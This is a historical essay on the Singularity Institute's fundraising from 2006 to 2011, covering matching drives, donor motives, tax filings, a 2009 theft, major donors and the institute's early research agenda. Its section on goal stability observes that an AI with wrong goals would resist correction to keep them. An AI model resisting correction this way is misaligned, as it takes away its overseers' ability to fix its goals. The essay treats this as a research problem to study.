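The 2006 drive was mostly meant to build the organisation. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopaedia article, the institute wanted the money for more full-time staff, another research fellow and the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford.

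A year later the institute set a much higher goal of $400,000, half from donors and half from matching money. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced that the money would pay for long-term research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quoted the appeal, which began by saying that humanity would likely create a powerful AI in the coming decades and that the institute existed to confront "the opportunity and the risk".

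Fight Aging!, a blog about longevity research, called the institute a friendly competitor of the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-ageing charity. The institute and the foundation shared major donors and volunteers. Many of the people the institute asked for money in 2007 were already donating in the hope of living much longer, so they probably needed little persuading that future technology could be wonderful.

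One LessWrong reader later thought the 2007 drive had raised less than half its goal by the deadline, while another recalled that it had raised about $270,000. By either account it missed its goal, and the next drive offered half as much matching money.

The institute's formal purpose changed at about the same time as its appeals. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose in tax filings from 2007 to 2009 was to develop safe, self-modifying AI and support research on it. In 2010 it added the aim to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances", which could also include work on dangers other than AI.

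### Yudkowsky's lessons in giving

By the time of the 2010 challenge, many likely donors had read Yudkowsky's essays about charity on LessWrong. In *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009), he called money the measure of how much a society cares about something. He gave the example of a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. If the lawyer worked an extra hour instead and donated the pay, the kitchen could hire somebody for five hours. Yudkowsky allowed that the lawyer might need the hour at the kitchen to stay motivated, but thought that people who really want something done should expect to pay for it.

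When the Tallinn–Evans drive succeeded, MIRI told donors in *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) that "Money is indeed the unit of caring". One donor had already announced a gift of "1,000 units of caring". Measuring care in money suited a charity whose work few supporters could do themselves.

*Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009) deals with motives for giving. It distinguishes "fuzzies", the warm feelings that come from helping, from "utilons", units of good actually done. Yudkowsky thought a person could get more of both by seeking them separately. He advised people to help someone in person for the warm feeling, then coldly calculate which charity does the most good per dollar and donate there. A charity that worked on a danger decades away could offer little warm feeling, so the institute had much to gain from donors who did not expect any.

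Readers took the same reasoning further and concluded that a donor should give everything to one charity. The economist Steven Landsburg had argued for this in the 1990s. A reader gave an example in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, the LessWrong thread about the second drive. If one charity does two units of good per pound and another does one, £100 to the better charity does 200 units, and an even split does 150. Investors spread their money to protect themselves from bad luck, but a donor who cares only about the total good done has no such reason to split a gift. The argument assumes that the gift is too small to use up the better charity's best opportunities.

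Yudkowsky agreed with Landsburg but said he didn't usually press the point, because he assumed that people were weak-willed and fragile about charity. Another reader wanted to give half to something like GiveWell's recommendations, in case a fear of unfriendly AI was irrational, but could find no mathematical reason to split the money. If only the total good matters, there is no such reason. Doubt about the institute lowers the estimate of what a gift to it achieves, but the donor should still give everything to whichever charity then has the highest estimate.

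### "Lesser odds of human extinction"

The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge had five sponsors: Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik. They promised to match every gift until 28 February, up to $100,000. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* described the "returns" on a gift as "greater odds of a positive Singularity and lesser odds of human extinction". The appeal did not say how large the change in those odds would be or what a positive Singularity would be like.

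The appeal said that the institute had spent almost a decade asking how humanity could benefit from powerful technology and avoid risks "up to and including human extinction". This overstated the institute's attention to risk in its early years, before Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger.

The institute was fairly modest about its achievements. It called creating Friendly AI difficult and said it was "in it for as long as it takes". It claimed to have made AI risk better known in academia, formed communities devoted to clearer thinking, and looked into other ways of reducing the worst risks, but it did not claim a result in Friendly AI research. Readers could learn from the appeals why the subject mattered, but not why this group was likely to succeed at it.

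The appeal also left out the theft that the institute had discovered the month before. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the loss at $118,803, more than the institute was asking the public to give. The institute may not have known the full amount yet, but a donor deciding whether to trust a small charity with money would have wanted to know about the theft.

Supporters spread the appeal through blogs. Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* quoted an assurance that the institute had put more details of its work online "than ever before". Khan's last-day reminder on the same site, *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, said that about a third of his readers were sympathetic to transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits.

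That weekend the institute was still $11,840 short. A student asked on LessWrong whether to give now or pay off student loans first. The answer depends on the institute's discount rate, meaning how much more a dollar is worth to it this year than next. A supporter asked Vassar, the institute's president, and reported that the rate was higher than the interest on student loans "by any estimate", adding "If you can give now, please do." This was bold advice for somebody in debt, and the supporter gave no figures. MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) announced on 1 March that the drive had reached its goal the day before, bringing the total to $200,000 with the matching money.

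### Choosing a paper to fund

The most unusual feature of the 2010 challenge was that donors could choose a project. Once donors had fully funded a proposal, the institute would publicly commit itself to doing the work. Donors' comments, and a later account by Carl Shulman, show what was on offer:

- a paper on how to contain a superintelligence
- a paper on the possibility of a hard takeoff
- a paper on whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into a computer) and its relation to other kinds of AI
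- a paper on collective action problems, in which each AI developer has a reason to take risks that all of them would rather avoid
- a paper on whether human goals are coherent
- a paper on software minds and economic growth
- a paper on AI risk as a cause for philanthropy, which one donor described as working out how many lives a dollar could save
- a list of common questions about the Singularity, with answers
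- grants for visiting researchers.

*SIAI Matching Challenge* (Alan, 2009) reproduced the budget for a paper on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that we exist to observe anything. The institute's standard estimate for a conference paper was 1.25 months of one person's work. It multiplied this by 1.5 because the paper had to bring many topics together, giving about 1.9 months. At $2,400 a month, the research would cost $4,560. Conference fees, a flight and a motel added $1,400, for a total of $5,960.

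These were low prices. A researcher at $2,400 a month costs $28,800 a year, well below the $50,000 implied by Salamon's talk. The drive's $200,000 would have bought 33 papers at the anthropics paper's price of $6,000. At eight lives per dollar, that paper would save about 48,000 people, but donors could not tell from its budget how it would do so.

Donors who gave $1,000 or more could ask Salamon about a new topic. Alan, a utilitarian who worried mainly about suffering, urged like-minded readers to do so, and was already paying the institute for a series of papers related to what AI might mean for wild animals. The institute was therefore willing to let donors' interests shape some of its research, at least when they paid for it.

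For most donors, choosing a project made less difference than it seemed to. The institute said that it would pay for some projects from general funds even if nobody chose them, so a gift to one of those freed other money for the institute to spend as it liked. A choice mattered only when it completed the budget of a project that would not otherwise have gone ahead. The collective action paper failed to get its funding. One donor who gave it €35 expected the money to end up in the general fund, and meant the gift as a hint about what the institute should work on.

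When the counter reached $100,000, $78,455 of it was in the general fund, leaving about $21,500 for everything else on the list. That would have paid for three papers at the price of the anthropics paper, even before matching. Shulman later wrote that donors had specifically funded only two, and that most people were not interested in choosing. A donor in India who gave $500 had considered the paper on lives per dollar, but decided that the institute was a better judge of how to use the money. The donor wrote that a good massage pillow for Yudkowsky would be money well spent if it brought Friendly AI forward by a couple of weeks.

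The published list of proposals was still useful to anyone who wanted to check whether the institute had done what it planned, but it disappeared. During the Tallinn–Evans drive, a reader asked on LessWrong why the institute had removed the page.

### "Optimal philanthropy"

MIRI thanked its two sponsors in *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) and asked whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defined as getting the greatest expected future benefit to humanity from each dollar. It then explained the intelligence explosion in one sentence and said such an explosion could change the world as much as the arrival of human intelligence had, "for better or for worse".

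Those last two words were the closest the institute itself came to describing a catastrophe. The appeal did not contain the words "extinction", "risk" or "Friendly AI". The institute wrote even less about what a good outcome would be than it had in the previous year's appeal, and promised only to "encourage a favorable outcome". A reader new to the institute could have finished the appeal without learning that it thought AI might kill everyone.

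Tallinn's statement was more direct. He wrote that people would hand over their place as the most intelligent species to machines this century, and that afterwards the machines would be "steering history rather than us". Since there was only one chance to get this right, he thought the importance of the institute's work "cannot be overestimated". This does not follow, because the problem might be as important as he said and the institute's chance of solving it might still be very small. He also said he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so it was worth following one ten time zones away. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was only two time zones from Estonia, but it also studied many other subjects.

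The second appeal gave much more detail about the institute's activities. Visiting Fellows came for two or three months at a time. The resident faculty had grown from three researchers to as many as four, and a book on rationality had reached its first draft. Staff and representatives had given over a dozen presentations at half a dozen conferences, and the Summit had brought together more than 600 people and 22 speakers. Donors could see that the institute was active and growing, which had been harder to tell a year earlier. But a donor interested in optimal philanthropy also needs to know what these activities achieved and whether another charity could have achieved more with the same money. The appeal did not compare the institute with any other charity.

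The institute seems to have recognised the gap. Its next appeal, from the summer of 2011, appears on the same page as MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). The institute planned to publish "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy" in the coming year. So it was using the phrase to raise money before it had published a full argument for the claim. One of the papers on the 2010 list could have supplied that argument.

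Thiel made a separate offer in December 2010. At an event for wealthy people in Silicon Valley, his foundation promised to match up to $1,000 from each guest to each of eight unusual organisations, including the Singularity Institute and groups working on floating cities and longer lives. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* guessed that about 200 people were there. If all of them had given the institute $1,000, it would have received about $200,000 in matching money, more than Tallinn and Evans were offering.

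### Did matching really double a gift?

One LessWrong reader thought donation matching sounded like blackmail, since the sponsors had money to spare for the institute but would withhold it unless other people met their demands by a deadline.

The reply was that both sides of a matching drive can gain. Suppose two people each think a dollar spent on themselves is worth 1.5 times as much as a dollar given to the institute. Neither will give alone, because that means losing 1.5 to gain 1. But if each gives only on condition that the other does, each loses 1.5 and gains 2. A matching drive lets them make that bargain without meeting.

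Matching increases the effect of a gift only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money. Evans, a long-time donor, helped sponsor both drives. If he would have given anyway, a matched dollar added only one dollar to the institute's funds. Neither appeal said what would happen to the sponsors' money if the drive fell short. Both drives reached their limits. In that case, as one supporter noted, an early gift may use up matching money that a later donor would have drawn. This probably mattered little in the 2010 drive, which barely reached its goal.

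Small gifts also made it easier for large donors to give. Under American tax law, a charity that depends too heavily on a few rich people can lose its status as a public charity.

### Giving in public

Donors to both drives announced their gifts on LessWrong, where readers rewarded them with karma, the site's points for popular comments. One wrote a cheque for $13,200. Another gave $100 and joked about loathing the institute but loving the chance to turn money into karma, and somebody else congratulated the institute on finding a way to sell the points.

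Announcing donations was an odd response to an essay that recommended buying good deeds and good feelings separately. One reader explained it by pointing to Yudkowsky's *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), which argued that people who pride themselves on independent thought tend to voice their objections and keep quiet when they agree. A donor who reads only objections may conclude that nobody else is giving. The announcements corrected that impression, but they also put pressure on people who could not afford much.

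The gift that attracted the most discussion was for $2,700, which the donor described as "the current balance of my bank account". The donor promised to find more before the deadline and later added $850. Several readers expressed admiration. One reader asked how the donor would cope with an emergency, and whether it was rational in general for people to give away all their savings.

The donor had not done that. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a fuller copy of the thread, the donor listed a secure, well-paid job, health insurance, a credit card with a high limit, no other debt, substantial savings in stocks and bonds, and family and friends who would help. The donor's only regret was not having more cash available.

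The readers then argued about an imaginary man named John, who has a reliable job and an overdraft but nothing else to fall back on. One reader gave him a 3 percent chance of losing his job within a year, and counted the $2,700 gift as worth 27 units and being out of work with no savings as a loss of 300. Giving then has an expected value of 0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300, or about 17 units, compared with about 1 for keeping the money. Giving would stop being worthwhile only if the hardship were about 33 times as bad as the gift was good.

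John's defender thought most people would rate eviction and ruined credit as far worse than that. A third reader answered that anyone who thinks giving the institute $10,000 is a good idea must already think it does more good than saving a child's life in a poor country, and asked whether an eviction was obviously 33 times worse than letting a child die. This is a fair challenge to somebody who believes the institute's whole case, but it makes John's duty to give depend on an estimate that nobody could check.

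His defender had a better argument, that John could build up an emergency fund before giving. He would give nearly as much over his lifetime and take far less risk. The first reader's own numbers support this. John loses 9 units in expectation by going without savings for a year, and the gift is worth 27, so he should wait unless the institute can do at least 50 percent more good with the money this year than next. Vassar had reportedly put the institute's discount rate above the interest rate on a student loan, but federal student loans in the United States then charged about 7 percent, far below 50 percent.

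## Who gave, how much, and for what reasons?

The donor who gave "the current balance of my bank account" got the most attention in the second drive, but gifts of that size were a small part of the Singularity Institute's income. Peter Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the money, according to *SIAI – An Examination* (2011) by Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no connection to the institute. Reinhart had expected to find many small gifts from enthusiasts when he went through the institute's tax filings that spring to decide whether to donate.

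### Income from 2006 to 2010

Most American charities report their finances to the tax authorities each year on Form 990, which the public can read. The institute's forms give this picture:

| Year | Money coming in | How the year ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Gifts rose sharply as large donors arrived | Surplus |
| 2007 | At least $323,000, from three donors alone | Surplus |
| 2008 | Less than the institute spent | Deficit, covered by money left over from 2007 |
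| 2009 | $631,794, including $432,139 in gifts | Surplus, before counting a theft |
| 2010 | $914,898, including $756,002 in gifts | Surplus of $270,229 |

The figures for 2010 come from ProPublica, and the account of 2006 to 2008 comes from Reinhart. The total for 2009 is the institute's gross receipts, its income before costs. Amy Willey, by then its chief operating officer, sent that number to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell after he interviewed the staff in February 2011.

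Apart from gifts, nearly all the institute's income came from the Singularity Summit, which had been free to attend until 2008. Summit income fell from $194,686 in 2009 to $158,891 in 2010, so the institute's growth between those years came entirely from donors, whose gifts rose by 75 percent.

The staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. That would make Thiel's share between 36 and 50 percent. If his $250,000 all arrived in 2010, then based on the tax filing, his share was lower, at a third of that year's gifts and 27 percent of all income.

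Reinhart also found mistakes in the forms. One sum in the 2004 filing was wrong by $4.86. More seriously, the institute reported starting 2006 with $95,105, although the previous year's form implied $165,284. He traced the gap to about $72,000 of 2005 spending that the institute had reported in one part of the form and apparently left out of another. Later balances came out as he expected, so he concluded that no money was missing. In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), Reinhart had counted part of Yudkowsky's pay twice until Yudkowsky corrected him in the comments.

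His main worry was how little the institute had saved. It had about $170,000 at the end of 2009, calculated by subtracting its 2010 surplus from the $439,831 it had at the end of 2010. It spent $644,669 in 2010. At that rate, the 2009 savings would have lasted about three months without new gifts, and the 2010 savings about eight. But in 2011 its spending rose to $955,744 while gifts fell to $664,211, and it ended the year with a small deficit.

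### How few people paid for it

The $323,000 in the table's row for 2007 consists of $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel had offered to match up to $200,000 that year. If his whole gift was matching money, other donors to the drive gave another $125,000, for a total of $250,000, close to the $270,000 that one LessWrong reader remembered.

By a similar estimate, seven people gave $475,000 in 2010, or 63 percent of the year's gifts. Thiel gave about $250,000, the five sponsors of the first drive had promised up to $100,000, and Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans had promised up to $125,000 for the second. Evans sponsored both drives and is counted once. The real share may have been lower, because parts of the drives fell in December 2009 and January 2011, or higher, if any of the seven gave more than they had promised.

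Reinhart pointed out that the institute would have to cut its work if it lost a single major donor, and he wanted it to be able to spend more each year than any one person gave. He suggested that LessWrong readers form teams to write grant applications, compete for prizes or sell software on the institute's behalf.

The tax rule on public charities gave the institute another reason to want more donors. To qualify, an organisation normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the organisation's total support over five years. For a charity that receives $2.5 million in that time, the limit is $50,000 per donor, so a single gift of $250,000 adds only $50,000 of public support, while $1,000 gifts from 250 donors add the full $250,000. This made $1,000 from an ordinary reader slightly more valuable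 to the institute than another $1,000 from Thiel.

The institute had trouble finding such people outside its own circle. In 2011 Louie Helm, who helped run its fundraising, told Reinhart's readers that the institute's page on Causes, a donation service linked to Facebook, was stuck at $9,606. That made it roughly the 350th most popular cause on the site. The total was equal to a little over 1 percent of what donors gave the institute in 2010. Helm's appeal soon raised it past $10,000.

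The winter drive of 2010–11 had two sponsors, but the next one, in the summer of 2011, had nineteen for the same $125,000 in matching money. The sponsors listed in the Singularity Institute's appeal (2011) included Luke Nosek (another co-founder of PayPal), the company Quixey, someone identified only as "Clippy", and Helm himself. The average of about $6,600 each is still a large gift for most people, but the institute no longer needed one or two rich sponsors to hold a drive.

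### The theft of 2009

A former contractor stole $118,803 from the institute, equal to 27 percent of the gifts it received in 2009. Without the theft, the institute would have ended the year with about $288,000, so it lost roughly two-fifths of its savings. An early report put the loss at $51,000, which suggests the institute did not know the full amount at first.

Some donors did hear about it at the time. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* recalled an email that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, sent in December 2009. Vassar wrote that the institute had trusted this person, who had taken advantage of that trust, and that legal action limited what he himself could disclose. The commenter did not know whether the email had gone only to donors or also to newsletter subscribers.

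The contractor had needed access to the accounts for the job, and the institute had not put enough checks on that access. The institute then let board members view its bank accounts online at any time, and the board began to review transactions at its monthly meetings. The board's membership also changed, and by 2011 it consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. Large donors now held a majority on the board that supervised the spending of their money, so they were much better protected than small donors.

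The institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing, partly to deter others. Most of the money was still missing in 2011, though *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the institute eventually recovered some.

Some LessWrong readers thought the theft counted against the institute's whole mission. One called it embarrassing that an organisation trying to protect humanity had not protected itself from one of the most common organisational risks. Another argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing money, so an institute working on dangerous AI would need security to match the danger. A third replied that Yudkowsky's AI research was separate from the rest of the organisation, and that people more often complained that he was too secretive about it. The institute also had no powerful AI to steal in 2009. The theft is better evidence about the institute's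 management than about its research, though donors were paying for both.

The institute did report the theft, even though, as Yudkowsky later said, the board expected disclosure to reduce donations. He had read that a typical embezzler moves from one charity to the next until one accepts the embarrassment of prosecuting. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. Donors who avoid every charity with a known theft may therefore end up favouring charities that hide thefts.

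An outside accountant prepared the institute's tax forms but did not audit its books. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists accountants' reviews from 2012 on and full audits from 2016. A review is cheaper and much less thorough than an audit, because the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem wrong.

### Peter Thiel

Thiel began giving at the end of 2005, joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006 and helped found the Summit that year. The institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, ten months before his first matching drive. One commenter on Reinhart's draft suspected that Thiel would never have supported it if it had stayed in Georgia. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it.

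Thiel best stated his reasons in the summer 2011 appeal. He said he wanted to encourage serious research on how to make AI "friendly to humans rather than hostile". He praised the staff as very talented people working on the right problem with very little money. He said the key question for an investor was "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" and considered the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

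Thiel clearly accepted that AI might be hostile, but the statement does not mention extinction. It is an incomplete guide to his views, because the institute chose the passage for a fundraising page and cut it in several places. By leverage, he meant how much good each dollar does, which depends on how neglected a problem is as well as how serious it is. His $250,000 could cover almost 40 percent of the institute's spending in 2010, while the same gift to a large university would have changed very little. An investor who thinks this way could support many unrelated causes, as Thiel did at his event for wealthy guests in December 2010.

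In those years Thiel also argued that technological progress outside computing had slowed badly. A donor with that worry has a reason to support an organisation that plans to build a friendly superintelligence, since such a machine could speed up progress in every field. As long as the institute hoped both to build the machine and to make it safe, either desire for the benefits or fear of the danger would have been a reason to donate.

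These motives became easier to tell apart when the institute lost hope of building a safe AI in time. At the Oxford Union in early 2023, Thiel recalled that its people had seen general AI as the most important technology in history and had meant to make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that they no longer seemed to be working very hard on it and had become much more pessimistic. He complained that they had gone from transhumanism to Luddism in about fifteen years. In the autumn of 2025, according to press reports of leaked recordings, he told a private audience in San Francisco that a modern Antichrist would be somebody who wants to stop all science, and he named Yudkowsky as an example.

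Thiel's later account suggests that he thought he was funding work to make progress safe, and that he lost interest when safety came to mean stopping progress. But he gave that account after he and the institute had come to disagree about almost everything, and people often remember their old motives in a way that suits their present views. His 2011 statement is better evidence of what he thought at the time, and in it he did say he wanted research on how to keep AI from being hostile.

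### The same investor and DeepMind

Thiel also met people at the Summit who were about to build advanced AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the August 2010 meeting in San Francisco. They were looking for an investor in a company whose goal was general intelligence, which few investors took seriously at the time.

Hassabis has often described how he got Thiel's attention. He knew that Thiel heard business pitches all the time and had been a strong chess player when he was young, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked to him about why chess is such a good game. He suggested that the reason is the balance between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move very differently. Thiel was interested enough to invite the founders back to explain their company. He became its first major investor and reportedly put in £1.4 million (about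 $2.25 million at the time), nine times what the institute's staff said he had given it in a year. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind early.

This was less of a contradiction than it may seem now, because the institute still hoped for a safe superintelligence, and somebody would have to build it. In 2011 Legg told LessWrong readers that he rated AI as the greatest risk of the century. Somebody who thought general AI was coming anyway could reasonably want people like him in charge of an early attempt.

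However, it complicates the case for giving, because donors to the institute also supported the Summit, the conference where DeepMind found its first large investor. The meeting made little difference if DeepMind would have raised the money elsewhere within a few months. But if the company would otherwise have failed, the Summit may have done more to speed up AI than the institute's few researchers could do to make it safe. Salamon's calculation at the 2009 Summit did not account for this kind of effect.

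### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn came to the institute after Thiel. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good answer to their argument. He found nobody and became a donor.

This story comes from people who were trying to impress Karnofsky. A few days of conversation are also a weak test of an argument about the future of humanity, and the people best placed to refute it may never have thought about it. But the story is persuasive evidence of Tallinn's motive, because someone who gives to belong to a group, or because the technology is exciting, has no need to look for a refutation first.

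In his December 2010 appeal, Tallinn wrote that humanity would have "only one shot" at handing over to smarter machines. If this is true, people cannot learn from a failed attempt, as they did with early aircraft and bridges, and must do the safety research before they know exactly what they need. Thiel's argument about leverage would weaken as other donors arrived and each dollar made less difference, but Tallinn's would hold until someone knew how to make superintelligence safe.

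The two men's later giving fits this difference. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By then the fear of AI and the hope of faster progress called for different policies, and Tallinn signed the letter while Thiel was complaining about Luddites.

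Thiel and Tallinn evidently had confidence in Vassar as well as in the institute's argument, and some of their earlier giving may have reflected their confidence in him. When Vassar left the institute in 2012 to start MetaMed, a company unrelated to AI risk that offered rich clients personal reviews of medical research, Tallinn joined him in the venture and Thiel invested $500,000.

### Evans, Cartmell and Zahra

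The other three said much less about their reasons, so their actions are the best guide. Edwin Evans, a co-founder of the software company Linc Global, helped sponsor all three drives between 2009 and 2011. ProPublica's records list him as the board's unpaid chair from 2014 to 2022, and he was still an unpaid member in 2024. His gifts to the institute total at least $500,000.

Evans gave money and time for fifteen years, so he must have believed in the work, but his record does not show which part of it he valued most in 2010. He stayed after the institute gave up its plan to build a Friendly AI and began to call for a halt. A person who mainly wanted the Singularity to come sooner would probably have left, as Thiel did, so Evans was more likely concerned about the danger, at least by then.

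Zahra's and Cartmell's motives are harder to judge. Together they gave $198,000 in 2007, and both were among the nineteen sponsors in 2011. The institute thanked them for their generosity but didn't say why they gave. Their return after four years suggests that their interest lasted. But the 2007 appeal covered both opportunity and risk, so a donor could have responded to either.

Reinhart, for example, had mixed reasons for giving. He was already concerned about existential risk from AI, which made him willing to consider a gift, but the institute's training in rational thinking was what first interested him, and he had pledged enough to send one person to a short course. He then studied the accounts and learned that the institute usually spent less than it received, that the Summit was not the drain on its funds he had expected, and that it was paying its officers less while running more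 programmes. These findings, rather than any new information about the probability of extinction, persuaded him to give more. He still had to settle the amount with his wife.

### The largest donors today

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it has had thousands of donors since 2000, but it still depends heavily on a few. Its list of those who have given at least $500,000 has twelve entries, including Tallinn, Evans, the Thiel Foundation and Richard Schwall, one of the sponsors from the summer of 2011. Zahra and Cartmell are not on the list.

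Five of the twelve donors made their money in cryptocurrency, an industry that barely existed in 2010. They are Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, three anonymous Ethereum investors, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar systems. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, is also on the list. It first gave to the institute in 2016, with a grant of $500,000, and in 2020 it committed $7.7 million over two years.

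The institute's income varies enormously because it depends on so few people. It received $25.8 million in gifts in 2021, a year of large cryptocurrency donations, and $595,907 in 2024. The 2024 total was less than the $756,002 that donors gave in 2010, even before adjusting for inflation, though by 2024 the institute was spending ten times as much. It made up the difference mainly from savings. One of the anonymous Ethereum investors joined the list in 2026.

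## What research did the argument favour, and what did the money pay for?

Most donors to the 2010 drive let the Singularity Institute choose its own projects, and it based its choices largely on its argument about risk. According to that argument, if the first superintelligence decides the outcome for everyone and defends whatever goals it starts with, nobody will be able to correct it later. Its goals would have to be right before anyone switched it on, so the institute put theory before experiment.

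Theoretical research was cheap because it needed people and hardly any equipment. It was also hard for donors to judge, because the machines it concerned did not exist and nobody could test it on them.

### From creating an AI to developing a theory

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purposes that the institute stated on its tax forms:

| From | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
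| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010 | To develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |

The 2000 statement describes a product. By 2010 the institute was instead promising a theory and a community of researchers, and it did not specify who would build the product.

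Yudkowsky's ambition had changed less than the tax forms suggest. A comment on the programmer Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) quotes a video from about 2011 in which Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for such a project, so donors in 2010 had been paying for preparations. With the right groundwork and team, the project itself could cost several million dollars a year, far more than the institute had ever raised.

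### Keeping a goal through a million changes

The institute expected most AIs to keep their goals because they would judge any change by the goals they already had, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. This is reassuring only if those goals are good, because an AI with the wrong goals would resist correction for the same reason.

Gandhi knows what the pill does, but an AI might misjudge a change to its own code. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might have to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophic error. If each change had a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the AI's goals, its chance of getting through them all would be 37 percent. If the risk were one in a billion, its chance would be 99.9 percent. Ordinary testing can't show that an error is that rare, so they hoped for mathematical proofs.

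The argument's proponents wanted to prove what an AI would try to do, and accepted that nobody could prove it would succeed. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell from its code that it would win, but inspecting the code might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described an idealised program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

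In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had called keeping a well-specified goal through self-modification "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but seven years later the staff told Karnofsky that this was still one of their main questions. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a specific obstacle, which follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. A consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. If an AI accepts a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is sound, it cannot approve one that reasons as powerfully as itself. Writing a program that refuses for the same reason as Gandhi therefore became a research problem in logic.

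### What should it want?

An AI that reliably kept its goals would still need good ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see this complexity through introspection. Moral views also change, mostly for the better, so an AI with the official values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Letting its values drift at random would be worse. They suggested that an AI might learn what people value by watching them, asking questions or scanning their brains.

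Choosing a moral theory from philosophy does not solve the problem either. Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton's 2009 paper *Which Consequentialism?* examined the proposal to build machines that judge actions by their consequences. Philosophers who accept that principle still disagree about which consequences count, whose welfare matters and how to add it up. People who hold such a theory usually also have ordinary moral feelings that keep them from applying it absurdly, which a machine that followed only the theory would lack.

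Yudkowsky proposed having the AI work out what people would want under better conditions. He imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called what Fred would want in this sense his "volition". Humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" is, in his words, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It includes people's wishes only to the extent that those wishes would agree.

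He suggested three measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when somebody would want a banana only until they got one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

The strength of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The AI would also need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

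This answer is more careful than a list of rules, and it works well for the example of 1800, since slaveholders who knew more and thought longer might have rejected slavery. But it depends on people's wishes converging. If they mostly didn't, the AI would do very little, and people would still need protection from the next AI. Yudkowsky also gave no method for computing anybody's volition, and thought that writing such a program with ordinary techniques was far beyond hopeless. He warned that arguing about what an AI should want was easy, fun and distracting, and compared it to planning the victory party before there was any prospect of winning. He thought the hardest part was designing any goal framework that would not wipe out humanity by accident.

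### Why pay for decision theory?

The institute's longest technical work of the period was Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which begins with a puzzle from the physicist William Newcomb. An almost infallible Predictor fills two boxes and leaves, and you then choose whether to take both or only box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the Predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

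If the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only box B get $990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes get $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken, so you take only box B. Under causal decision theory, you choose the action with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is already in box B, and taking both boxes always gives you an extra $1,000, so you take both.

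The evidential rule goes wrong in a different case. Suppose 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among people with the gene, chewing lowers the death rate from 99 percent to 89 percent, and among the rest it lowers it from 11 percent to 8 percent. Everybody should chew gum, but learning that you had chewed some would be alarming, so under the evidential rule it seems that you shouldn't.

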